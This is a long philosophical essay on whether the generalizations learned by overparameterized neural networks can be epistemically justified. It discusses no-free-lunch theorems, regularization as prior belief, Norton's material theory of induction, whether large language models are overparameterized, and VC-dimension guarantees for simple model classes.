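# Whether the generalizations learned by overparameterized neural networks can be epistemically justified

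## Why the same data support many generalizations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. To produce a network that tells spam from ordinary mail, people don't write down a rule but use a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the correct answers people have already given for a set of example messages. They then use the network on other messages, where its outputs go beyond the evidence, as any generalization does. Philosophers have long asked what reason there is to expect human inferences to be right, and the same question applies to these outputs.

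The question is harder for an overparameterized network, which has more weights than training examples and usually enough to fit the examples perfectly. Different settings of its weights can fit the same examples but give different predictions for new cases. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, call this a "one-to-many relation" between the evidence and the generalizations a network could learn from it. Something besides the examples must therefore determine which generalization the network learns, and researchers have proposed smoothness, simplicity and compression, among other things. The dispute is over whether relying on any of these can be justified by a reason that bears on truth or error.

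### From examples to a learned function

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights. It takes a small random batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. It then repeats this with the next batch, often making many passes through the whole collection. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and the network computes a single rule from inputs to outputs, the learned function, which is the "generalization" whose justification is in question. The model class is the set of all functions that a learning method could return. For a network, this means every function that some setting of its weights computes.

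*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the usual way to measure how well a learned function performs. The training error of a function h is the share of training examples it gets wrong. The true risk of h is the probability that it errs on a new example from the same source, written P(h(X) ≠ Y), where X is the input and Y the correct label. The generalization gap is the true risk minus the training error. These definitions assume that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed", assumption). Without this assumption, a function has no single probability of error. We can calculate the training error. The true risk is unknown, but the error on examples kept out of training gives an estimate of it.

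*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The network had 1,649,402 weights, more than 27 for every photograph. Without the usual training aids, it classified all of its training images correctly and 85.75 percent of the test images, so its generalization gap was about 14 percentage points. Researchers call such a perfect fit to the training data interpolation, and they call it benign when the function still predicts well on new data.

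Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the simplest learning rule, chooses a function with the lowest training error in the model class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this rule is incomplete. Someone has to choose the model class, because without any restriction there are always functions that fit the examples perfectly and differ elsewhere. And when several functions in the class share the lowest training error, the learner needs another way to choose among them.

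Regularization means accepting a worse fit to the training data to get a function that scores better on another criterion, such as simplicity. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one function over others that fit the data equally well, and it is implicit when nobody designed it in. An interpolating network fits its training data perfectly, so its choice among perfect fits has to come from an inductive bias. Spelda and Stritecky use "regularization" more loosely, for any constraint that limits the candidate functions in advance. For them, a regularization principle is any general rule about which functions to prefer.

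### Counting what the examples leave open

Suppose a spam filter looks at ten yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it contains a link and whether the sender is in the address book. Ten such features allow 2^10, or 1,024, different inputs. If a user labels 100 of these inputs as spam or not spam, each of the remaining 924 could go either way, so 2^924 complete labelings (a 279-digit number) agree with the user's labels. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, treats each way of sorting a set of emails as the view of a hypothetical user. In those terms, the 100 labels fit 2^924 users equally well.

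For any unlabelled input, each labeling that fits the data and marks the input as spam has exactly one partner that marks it as not spam and agrees everywhere else. So exactly half of the labelings that fit the data, 2^923, mark that input as spam. This holds whatever the 100 labels were, even if every one was "spam". Further examples reduce the number of labelings, but those that remain are still evenly split on each unlabelled input. After 1,023 labels, only two labelings remain, and they disagree about the last input.

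The same count shows how often a learned function is wrong across the possible labelings. Any function a method returns errs on none of the 924 inputs under one labeling, on all of them under another, and on half of them on average. Its error on those inputs lies between 45 and 55 percent for more than 99.7 percent of the labelings. A function that makes the opposite prediction on every one of these inputs has the same distribution of errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand, in which someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, color and smell. There are eight possible bowls and 256 labelings. Once six bowls have been labeled, four labelings remain possible, and any prediction about the other two bowls is entirely right under one of them, half right under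 two and entirely wrong under one.

A large network can represent all of these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labeling of n examples with d features each. For the spam filter, 2,058 weights are enough to reproduce any labeling of all 1,024 inputs.

Wolpert (1996) generalized this count in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, as one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. The theorem concerns off-training-set error, the error on inputs that do not occur among the training examples. With two labels and all mistakes counted equally, every learning algorithm has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2 when averaged evenly over all possible relations between inputs and labels. In this sense, for any two algorithms, as many situations favor one as favor the other. Wolpert's example of such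 a pair is cross-validation, the common practice of choosing the learning method that does best on successive held-out portions of the data, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

The even averaging is an assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert gave no good reason for it. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need it, which is that for any rule that picks a function from data alone, there is a situation where that rule does badly and some other rule does well. This claim allows guarantees relative to a chosen model class, but it is enough to show that fitting the data well does not, by logic alone, make low error outside that data likely. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concluded that anyone who trains a neural network to fit data and then relies on it in the real world is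 implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

David Hume raised a version of this problem in 1739, when he asked what justifies inferring from past loaves of bread that the next will nourish. In Henderson's reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Induction*, pure reasoning cannot justify the inference, since a loaf that fails to nourish involves no contradiction. Reasoning from experience cannot justify it either, because it assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what needs justifying. The entry's current edition treats the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the first half of that dilemma. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle" is even closer to the spam filter example. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green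 and grue, yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for the next one. These hypotheses correspond to two labelings that agree on the training data, and the rule "continue the pattern" cannot decide between them because both continue a pattern.

### What a justification has to deliver

An epistemic justification gives a reason to expect truth, or at least low error. Many good reasons for choosing one learned function over another are pragmatic instead. A small network may run on a phone, cost less to train, or be easier for an auditor to read, but none of this makes its next answer more likely to be correct. Spelda and Stritecky make a similar argument against appeals to simplicity, since training the simplest possible model is a different goal from correct inference about unobserved cases. Henderson notes an intermediate case, in which someone with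 no reason to think a particular inductive conclusion true might still show that an inductive procedure is a good means to an epistemic end. That is weaker than a reason for the conclusion, but it is still epistemic because the aim is to get things right.

A reason can support a learning method, a regularization principle, or the particular function that one network has learned. A method, such as stochastic gradient descent on a given architecture, can have a good record or a proof in its favor. So can a principle such as "prefer the simpler function", which many methods might share. But this support does not automatically extend to the learned function, which is what a user of the spam filter cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a closely related point that the philosopher Ian Hacking made about statistical inference: a procedure can be "usually right" without its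 result being "credible on each occasion of use". A method that returns a good function from 99 samples in 100 returns a bad one from the other, and nobody can tell from the guarantee which sample they have.

A learned function can be justified even if the principle used to select it is not. Spelda and Stritecky argue that common regularization principles are hard to justify and conclude that the generalizations of overparameterized networks are too, which seems too quick. If someone picked a spam filter by tossing coins and it then sorted the next 10,000 messages almost without error, we would have a reason to trust that filter but still no reason to trust coin-tossing as a way to pick filters.

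Finally, justifications differ in how much they assume. The most ambitious would assume nothing about the domain. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this an absolute justification and denies, on no-free-lunch grounds, that any model class can have one. A conditional justification states its assumptions and derives low error, or a small generalization gap, from them. Its strength depends on those assumptions. The i.i.d. assumption alone is modest by the standards of the field, while assuming that the true labeling is simple may come close to assuming the conclusion. Testing supports a finished function by checking it on examples not used in training. It needs no theory of why training picked that function, and so no separate defense of simplicity or smoothness. It still faces Hume's problem of induction, because the tested cases must resemble future ones.

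### Whether large language models are overparameterized

Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers like those of Zhang and colleagues, which clearly have more weights than training examples. This is less obvious for large language models. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller collection, such as instructions paired with good answers.

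Recent sources contradict one another about pretraining. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts the number of weights in modern language models far above the number of training tokens. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) holds that these models are "in many cases not overparametrized". Published counts favor the second view. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures for two well-known models, and *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) for two smaller ones:

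| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | about 300 billion | about 1.7 | *From Small to Large Language Models* |
| LLaMA 3 (70B) | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | over 210 | *From Small to Large Language Models* |
| LLaMA3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | *Hyperloop Transformers* |
| OLMo3-7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | about 860 | *Hyperloop Transformers* |

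The "compute-optimal" recipe, which aims at the best model for a given amount of computation, calls for about 20 training tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that this ratio stays constant as models grow, so size alone does not make them overparameterized. If a model counts as overparameterized when it has more weights than training tokens, these models are not overparameterized in pretraining, and results that depend on perfect fit need further argument before they apply to them.

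The same data still support many generalizations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible passages of 100 tokens, while fifteen trillion training tokens is about 10^13. Nearly everything a model may be given therefore lies outside its training text. A model with far fewer weights than tokens cannot reproduce every conceivable labeling of that text, so its architecture rules out many functions before training begins, but the choice of architecture is not part of the data. Quite different designs can also score almost the same. One comparison in *Hyperloop Transformers* covers three networks with between 136 and 241 million weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Their perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts text, were all just above 12 and within 0.04 of one another. Scores this close give almost no reason to prefer one of the three networks,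 though they do not prove that the networks would answer differently on new text.

In fine-tuning, a model usually has more weights than training tokens. Fifty thousand sample answers of 200 tokens each come to ten million tokens, so a model with a billion weights has a hundred weights per token. The model is then overparameterized in the ordinary sense, and its pretrained weights help determine which of the many possible fits it reaches. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute the loss to pretrained weights that had become more sensitive to any later change, a property that nobody chose and that the fine-tuning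 examples did not correct.

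## Smoothness, simplicity and compression as general principles

Spelda and Stritecky give the fullest statement of the doubt that anything can justify a choice among functions that fit the data equally well. They start from mathematicians' earlier finding that learning from examples is an ill-posed inverse problem. It is an inverse problem because it infers a function from the observations that function produced. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution, which changes only slightly when the data change slightly.

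A very small spam filter can fail in both ways. It uses weights w₁ and w₂ to compute a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two measured features of a message. Suppose the only training message has both features equal to 1 and a correct score of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2), but for a new message with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 these filters give scores of 1, 0.5 and 3. If a second training message has features 1 and 1.01 and a correct score of 1, the only perfect fit to both messages is (1, 0). Recording the second score as 1.02, a change of 2 percent, would move the only perfect fit to (−1, 2).

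Regularization makes such problems solvable by narrowing the set of candidates. This lowers the estimation error, the loss from picking the wrong candidate on limited data, but it can also raise the approximation error, the loss from having no good candidate to pick. Whether a constraint excludes the good candidates depends on the true function, which the training data do not determine. For Spelda and Stritecky, a learned function is therefore only as well justified as the constraint used to select it.

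### The common constraints

Weight decay is the most familiar constraint. Training then minimizes

training loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

where the training loss measures misfit, for instance as a sum of squared errors, and λ is a number that the designer chooses. With λ = 0.1 and only the first training message, the filter above gets two weights of 0.476. With both messages it gets (0.486, 0.488), and changing the second score to 1.02 moves the weights only to (0.490, 0.493). The problem now has one stable solution, although the filter no longer fits the data perfectly.

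Small weights also make a function smooth. If two messages differ by a distance d, their scores differ by at most d times √(w₁² + w₂²). In deeper networks, small weights still limit how quickly the output can change, though less tightly. For a curve f, a designer can penalize roughness directly by adding λ∫f″(x)²dx to the loss, a penalty that is zero for a straight line. Either penalty helps only if similar inputs tend to have similar correct answers. This condition fails if, for example, a message counts as spam whenever it has an odd number of suspicious features, because changing any one feature then reverses the correct answer.

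Simplicity often means having few adjustable constants. The learner then minimizes training loss + λk, where k is the number of constants, which is 2 for a straight line, 3 for a quadratic and 9 for an eighth-degree polynomial.

Minimum description length expresses the preference for simplicity in bits. The learner picks the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to send the training labels D to someone who already has the inputs and knows H. Sending 1,000 spam labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. Sending them with a 50-bit rule that gets 20 labels wrong takes about 198 bits, because the receiver also needs 10 bits for the number of exceptions and 138 to identify them. A 300-bit rule without exceptions takes 310 bits, since the number of exceptions must still be sent, so the learner picks the 50-bit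 rule even though it makes mistakes on the training data.

In the most general version, an object's length is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. This length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference has an upper limit that is the same for every object, but the limit can be large compared with a small data set. In a language with a basic word for "grue", the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue is as short as the hypothesis that they are green.

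Spelda and Stritecky also discuss the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 and which applies compression inside the model. A network turns its input X into an internal representation T and predicts the label Y from T. The principle is to make

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

as small as possible. Here I(A; B), the mutual information, is the number of bits that knowing A tells someone about B, and β is the value placed on information about the label. Suppose a message has ten independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and is spam exactly when it contains a link. A representation that keeps all ten features scores 10 − β, one that keeps only the link scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. Keeping only the link therefore always beats keeping everything, and it beats keeping nothing once β exceeds 1. The calculation needs the true probabilities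 of messages and labels, though, and a learner has to estimate those from the same limited examples.

### Weight decay as a prior belief

There is a second way to read weight decay, and it can look like a justification. A Bayesian gives every setting of the weights a prior probability p(w) before seeing any data, then updates by Bayes' theorem, so that p(w | D) is proportional to p(D | w)p(w). Suppose the recorded scores contain Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance σ², and the prior for each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². The negative logarithm of p(D | w)p(w) is then, apart from a constant,

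Σ(y − f(x))² / 2σ² + Σw² / 2τ².

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the sum of squared errors plus (σ²/τ²)Σw². This is weight decay with λ = σ²/τ², so weight decay selects the most probable weights under that prior. Choosing λ = 0.1 amounts to believing that a typical weight is about three times as large as a typical noise term. *The Curve Fitting Problem*, by Bandyopadhayay, Boik and Basu, defends a general version of this idea, in which a theory's prior probability measures its simplicity and its likelihood measures its fit.

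The mathematics is correct, but it replaces the question of why small weights should predict well with the question of why small weights are probable. The physics of a coin toss explains the probabilities of its outcomes, as the philosopher of science John Norton points out in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), but no comparable natural process sets the probabilities of a spam filter's weights.

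More data do not always help either. In the small filter, messages with both features equal to 1 carry information only about the sum w₁ + w₂. Under the Gaussian prior, the difference w₁ − w₂ is independent of the sum, so even a million such messages do not change the learner's beliefs about the difference. But predictions for messages with only one of the two features depend on that difference.

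A uniform prior over all labelings doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves each unlabeled message at a probability of 1/2 however many other messages are labeled, as the earlier count showed. Learning requires a prior that assigns some labelings more probability than others. Norton complains that a "mythical prior probability distribution", which people form before any evidence, determines what all later evidence means.

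### The argument against principles that hold everywhere

Spelda and Stritecky target principles that people treat as uniform, that is, as guides to good learning in any domain. Their argument, in numbered steps, is roughly as follows.

1. Many functions fit the training data, and a regularization principle selects one of them.
2. There is a reason to expect low error from the selected function only if there is a reason to expect it from the principle.
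3. Defenders of the principle hold that it is a reliable guide in every domain, so its justification needs confirmation from every domain.
4. All the confirmation anyone has comes from domains that people have already examined.
5. A justification that stops at those domains is incomplete.
6. A justification that goes further infers from examined domains to unexamined ones. This is one more inductive generalization, and it depends on a principle of the kind in question, so the justification is circular.
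7. Therefore no principle of this scope has a complete, non-circular justification, and neither do the functions that networks learn by relying on it.

The second step is too strong, since a good track record can justify trusting even a spam filter picked by tossing coins. The rest of the argument, which concerns the principles themselves, is more convincing.

Replacing simplicity with compression does not help, since the argument applies to both. It can add a problem, because the two can disagree. For example, a rule that marks an input x as spam when sin(αx) is positive has one adjustable constant, so by that count it is simpler than a straight line. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* uses this family of rules as an example of extreme flexibility, since it can reproduce every labeling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs. Covering all 2ⁿ labelings of n inputs takes 2ⁿ different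 values of α, and writing down most of those values takes about n bits, as many as the labels themselves. The rule therefore usually fails to compress the labels, even though it has only one constant. Choosing between the two standards takes a further principle. Spelda and Stritecky suggest meta-induction, Gerhard Schurz's method of weighting competing predictors by their past success.

They have no such complaint about regularizers that encode known facts of a domain. One of their examples is a network that completes partly filled Latin squares, grids where each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column. A designer can add a penalty to the loss for every answer that repeats a symbol in a row or column. The penalty checks whether the answer obeys a rule that is true by definition of the task, regardless of how simple the network's function is. It still leaves some choices open, because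 two networks can obey the rule and complete the same grid differently.

### Bismuth, wax and bird tracks

The contrast between universal principles and facts of a domain comes from the material theory of induction, which Norton set out in 2003. He compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples of wax do. The form is identical, yet chemists accept the first on the strength of a few samples, and the second is fragile. Norton's explanation is that samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. (He writes "generally" because some elements, such as sulfur, have several forms with different melting points.)

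So a fact about elements justifies the first inference, while the pattern "some As are Bs, therefore all As are Bs" justifies neither on its own. Norton holds that every good inductive inference relies on facts about its subject in this way, or as he puts it, "All induction is local." People can then assess the risk of error by investigating the fact an inference rests on, whereas if it rested on a general rule, they would have to judge how reliable the rule is overall, which is close to impossible.

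In his later book *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton applies the theory to simplicity. A line of alternating left and right footprints on a beach suggests one bird, and people might defend that guess as simpler than two one-legged birds hopping in step. If tracks crisscross the sand in all directions, a single bird is still the simplest explanation by that standard, but a flock is the better guess. Knowledge about birds explains both judgments, while a rule of preferring the fewest causes explains only the first. The rule also can't be justified by claiming that nature contains no more than our explanations require, because carbon has three chemically identical isotopes even though chemists can explain its chemistry with a single kind of carbon.

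Norton's curve-fitting example bears most directly on machine learning. He generated points from the line y = x, with a little noise, for x between 0 and 0.9. A straight line fits them almost exactly. He then replaced x with z = arcsin x, which changes only how the data are written. The true curve becomes y = sin z, which no polynomial equals. Polynomials up to the fourth degree still fit well inside the range of the data but go wrong immediately outside it. The advice to prefer the curve with the fewest constants thus gives different predictions for different choices of variable, and it works only when the variable suits the facts.

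Weight decay has the same weakness. Suppose someone records the first feature of the small filter in a unit ten times smaller, so that its value in the single training message is 10 instead of 1. With λ = 0.1, the score of a new message that has only the first feature rises from 0.48 to 0.99. Designers commonly rescale all features to a similar range to avoid this, but rescaling is itself a judgment that the features deserve equal treatment.

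Background knowledge sometimes sets the whole order in which people try hypotheses. When a new comet appeared, nineteenth-century astronomers first fitted a parabola, then an ellipse if the parabola failed, and finally a hyperbola. They began with a parabola rather than a straight line because they knew that comets typically have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell from a parabola near the sun.

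### What licenses the licensing facts

The uniformity of chemical elements is itself a generalization that people learned from samples. Norton's first answer, in 2003, was that other facts support it, that further facts support those, and that the chain might end harmlessly in brute facts of experience. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly both objected in 2010. Kelly argued that just before anyone acquired a first piece of inductive knowledge, people knew only particular observations and what follows deductively from them, and none of this was general enough to justify the first inductive inference.

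Norton accepted that the objection needed a response. His reply, which he elaborates in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, is that investigators can adopt a general fact as a provisional hypothesis and use it to license their inferences. They must then find support for it or abandon the inferences. In a mature science, he argues, relations of support run in many directions rather than always leading to more general facts. The conservation of energy, for instance, rests on separate experiments with falling weights, springs, heat, chemical reactions and electric currents. Some of this support is circular. Since Einstein's E = mc², evidence for the conservation of mass in chemistry has supported the conservation of energy in physics, and vice versa.

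Norton considers such circles harmless unless they produce a contradiction or leave the matter undetermined. A universal rule that supports itself is in a worse position, because bad rules can also support themselves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a psychic looks into a crystal ball to check whether crystal gazing is reliable and concludes that it is.

This seems a good account of how an established science supports its general facts, but it is a less convincing answer to Hume, because each provisional hypothesis gains support only through inferences that depend on other hypotheses. Elliott Sober, whose treatment of induction Norton considers close to his own, concluded that Hume's skeptical thesis still stands. Norton thinks Sober concluded this because he tacitly assumed that support must run up a hierarchy. Either way, the reply is as useful to someone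 who trains networks as to a chemist. A researcher can hypothesize that smooth functions predict well on photographs, train with weight decay, and then look for evidence. The researcher eventually has to support the hypothesis, but only as a claim about photographs.

Other critics doubt that facts alone can justify inductive inferences. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main controversies among theories of induction depend on normative judgments about the proper standards and aims of induction. In spam filtering, for example, no fact about email determines how many junk messages are worth letting through to save one genuine message. This limits Norton's theory without refuting it, because facts could still determine how often each kind of mistake occurs. Richard Dawid argues that the theory cannot account for one inductive inference that seems intuitively good. *Does the Dome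 Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* tries to answer this criticism.

Philosophers also dispute whether anyone has to know the fact that licenses an induction. In 2003 Norton wrote that such facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. Weintraub objects that a person who wrongly believes bismuth is not an element has no justification for expecting all of it to melt at 271°C. De Grefte argues in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction* that the theory commits its supporters to externalism, the view that what justifies a belief can be inaccessible to the believer. Skeels finds two theories in Norton's work in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, one in which facts justify inferences and one in which knowledge of the facts does. Norton replies to all three that his theory concerns logical relations between propositions, and that what a person may reasonably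 believe is a separate question.

If a suitable fact holds but nobody knows it, a trained network's predictions may have good inductive support in Norton's sense even though its users have no reason to trust them.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is weak as an objection to simplicity in particular, because it counts equally against any rule of induction that claims to hold everywhere, including the rule that what has worked before will work again. Norton accepts this consequence and concludes that there are no universal rules. Spelda and Stritecky are more selective. They assume i.i.d. data and grant that ordinary induction is then justified, which leaves only the choice of regularizer to defend. But the i.i.d. assumption is itself a kind of uniformity assumption, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes, and nobody has confirmed it in every domain. If researchers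 may assume it for one collection of photographs because of how people gathered them, it is hard to see why they may not assume smoothness because of what photographs are like.

It is also unclear how many people need the claim under attack, that simpler functions predict better. That claim is false if it covers every possible labeling, because any learning rule does badly on some labeling. Practitioners often rely on a more modest claim, that weight decay usually lowers error on the kinds of problem for which people train networks. They try several values of λ, which can include zero, and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. To expect weight decay to help on the next problem, they must still assume that the problem resembles earlier ones, but this assumption is narrower and they can test it. The argument does have force against someone who explains a network's success on an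 unfamiliar kind of data by saying that simpler functions are more likely to be true, and gives no further reason.

The demand for confirmation also wrongly assumes that a preference for simplicity can be right only if the domains themselves are simple. Norton's own book contains a counterexample. When Edwin Hubble proposed in 1929 that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, he could have fitted a tenth-degree polynomial instead of a straight line. The line was easier to work with, and new data would have exposed it sooner if it were wrong, because the polynomial can fit many more data sets. Norton concludes that trying the simplest hypothesis first is good advice even if simple hypotheses are no more likely to be true.

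He classes this benefit as pragmatic, which seems slightly ungenerous, since the search aims to find the truth. Still, the benefit only justifies testing the straight line early, not believing it before it has been tested. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* makes the stronger claim that a preference for simplicity can provide guarantees about error without assuming that the truth is simple. If that is right, a general principle can be justified without being confirmed in every domain, and the third step of the argument fails.

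## The guarantee for simple model classes

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends simplicity using statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with when training error is a good guide to true risk. He published the core of the argument in *Minds and Machines* in 2025 and extended it to regularization in a later preprint with the same main title.

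### From one function to many

Suppose someone writes a spam filter before looking at any messages and then tests it on m messages drawn i.i.d. The share it gets wrong behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, so it is probably close to the filter's true risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 10,000 messages, the probability that they differ by more than about 0.014 is at most 5 percent.

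This reasoning fails for training because training uses the data to choose the function. Suppose there are 1,000 filters whose answers were fixed in advance by coin tosses, so that each has a true risk of about 50 percent. Each filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly labeling all ten messages in a training set, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62 percent. Empirical risk minimization would then pick a filter with zero training error, even though its true risk is about 50 percent.

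The remedy is a bound that holds for every function in the model class at once. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. In a class H with |H| functions, the probability that any function's training error is more than ε away from its true risk is therefore at most |H| × 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

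ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

For a class of 2^20 functions (about a million), 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √((13.9 + 3.7) / 20,000), or about 0.03. This is only about twice the margin for a single function, because the margin depends on the class size through its logarithm.

The same formula gives no useful bound for a large network. A million weights of 32 bits each can be set in 2^32,000,000 ways, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples, ε is about 15, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It would take about 11 million examples to bring ε below 1, and about 12 billion to bring it down to 0.03. The network may still predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a method can succeed without a simple class, even though the guarantee requires one.

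### Counting labelings

The formula also fails for a class with infinitely many functions, such as the straight lines that divide a plane into "spam" and "not spam". In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different labelings a class can produce on a given set of inputs. A class shatters a set of m inputs if its functions can produce all 2^m labelings of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

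Straight lines shatter the three corners of a triangle, since a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on one side. They cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. Straight lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3.

For the spam filter with ten yes-or-no features, there are 20 rules that look at only one feature and mark as spam either the messages that have it or those that lack it. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 4. Four messages can be labeled in 16 ways, which form eight pairs of opposites. Each feature's two rules produce one pair, so eight features can produce all 16 labelings if the messages are suitably chosen. Five messages can be labeled in 32 ways, which is too many for 20 rules. The class of all possible rules for these features shatters the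 entire set of 1,024 inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,024.

Once m exceeds the VC dimension, the number of ways a class can label m points grows much more slowly than 2^m. Straight lines can label 100 points in at most 9,902 of the roughly 10^30 possible ways. A version of the summing argument therefore still works for an infinite class.

A class has the uniform convergence property if, for any ε and δ, some number of examples is enough to make the training error of all its functions fall within ε of their true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ and whatever the distribution of examples. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory states that a class has this property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In the version Sterkenburg uses, the margin is, up to a constant factor,

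ε ≈ √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where d is the VC dimension.

An infinite VC dimension rules the property out. For any number m of training examples, such a class shatters some set of 100m inputs. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and all of them are spam. The training examples include at most 1 percent of them, and the class contains a function that labels those correctly and the rest incorrectly. This function has zero training error and a true risk of at least 99 percent.

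### Two guarantees and an argument from means to ends

Uniform convergence gives a guarantee that Sterkenburg, following the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, calls "what you see is what you get." If ε is 3 percentage points and the learned function has a training error of 4 percent, its true risk is between 1 and 7 percent, unless the sample was one of the rare unrepresentative ones. A training error of 40 percent would also show something useful, that even the best function in the class is poor.

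It also guarantees that empirical risk minimization is reliable, in the sense that it probably finds a function close to the best in the class. Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and the best function has a true risk of 10 percent. On a representative sample, that function's training error is at most 13 percent. The method picks a function with a training error no higher than that, so its true risk is at most 16 percent. In general, the true risk of the chosen function is within 2ε of the best function's.

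Sterkenburg argues from these ends to the means of achieving them. Anyone who wants the guarantees needs a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a smaller margin from the same data. This is a reason to express one's assumptions about a problem as the simplest class one can. The theorem covers every distribution, so this reasoning does not assume that the truth is simple. It also does not need the confirmation from every domain that Spelda and Stritecky demand of a general principle.

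The words "one can" are important because, without a limit, the advice would lead to a class containing a single function. Training error would track true risk very well, but there would be nothing left to learn. The theorem controls estimation error but not approximation error, so it doesn't guarantee that the class contains a good function. Prior knowledge about email, which comes from outside the theory, has to keep the class from becoming too simple.

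### Why the simplicity belongs to the class

The class of one-constant rules based on sin(αx), mentioned earlier, has infinite VC dimension. Setting α to 101π labels the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as spam, not spam and spam, because the products αx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. Setting α to 111π instead changes only the first label, to not spam. The tens digit of α/π controls the label of the first input, the hundreds digit controls that of the second, and so on, so a single constant can store any number of labels.

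Conversely, a class can have low capacity even though each of its members is complicated. Cosma Shalizi gives an example in the note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. Number all possible rules, and let a learner with n examples consider only the rules whose number is a prime no larger than n. When n is large, most of these rules have enormous numbers and so must be long programs, but there are few of them. With 1,000 examples there are 168 candidates, and the probability that at least one candidate with a true risk of 1 percent or more fits every example is below 1 percent.

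Daniel Herrmann turned this observation into an objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). (PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for guarantees of reliability.) Computer scientists had proved a theorem about algorithms that return short hypotheses, and took it to support a preference for simplicity. Herrmann proved a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would support a preference for complexity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that his analysis omits key elements of the original algorithms, which rule out such an opposite result. They nevertheless describe these algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods rather than a failed epistemic justification.

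Sterkenburg largely accepts Herrmann's point. The guarantee depends on how many labelings a class can produce, so it gives no reason to prefer a short function to a long one within the same class. But he argues that capacity is a reasonable measure of a class's simplicity, because a low-capacity class can fit few patterns. Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, prefer to treat capacity as an alternative to simplicity. On either view, the theorem does not support the claim that a network's learned function is probably right because it is simple. Herrmann and Sterkenburg have since made this point together in the 2026 paper on benign interpolation.

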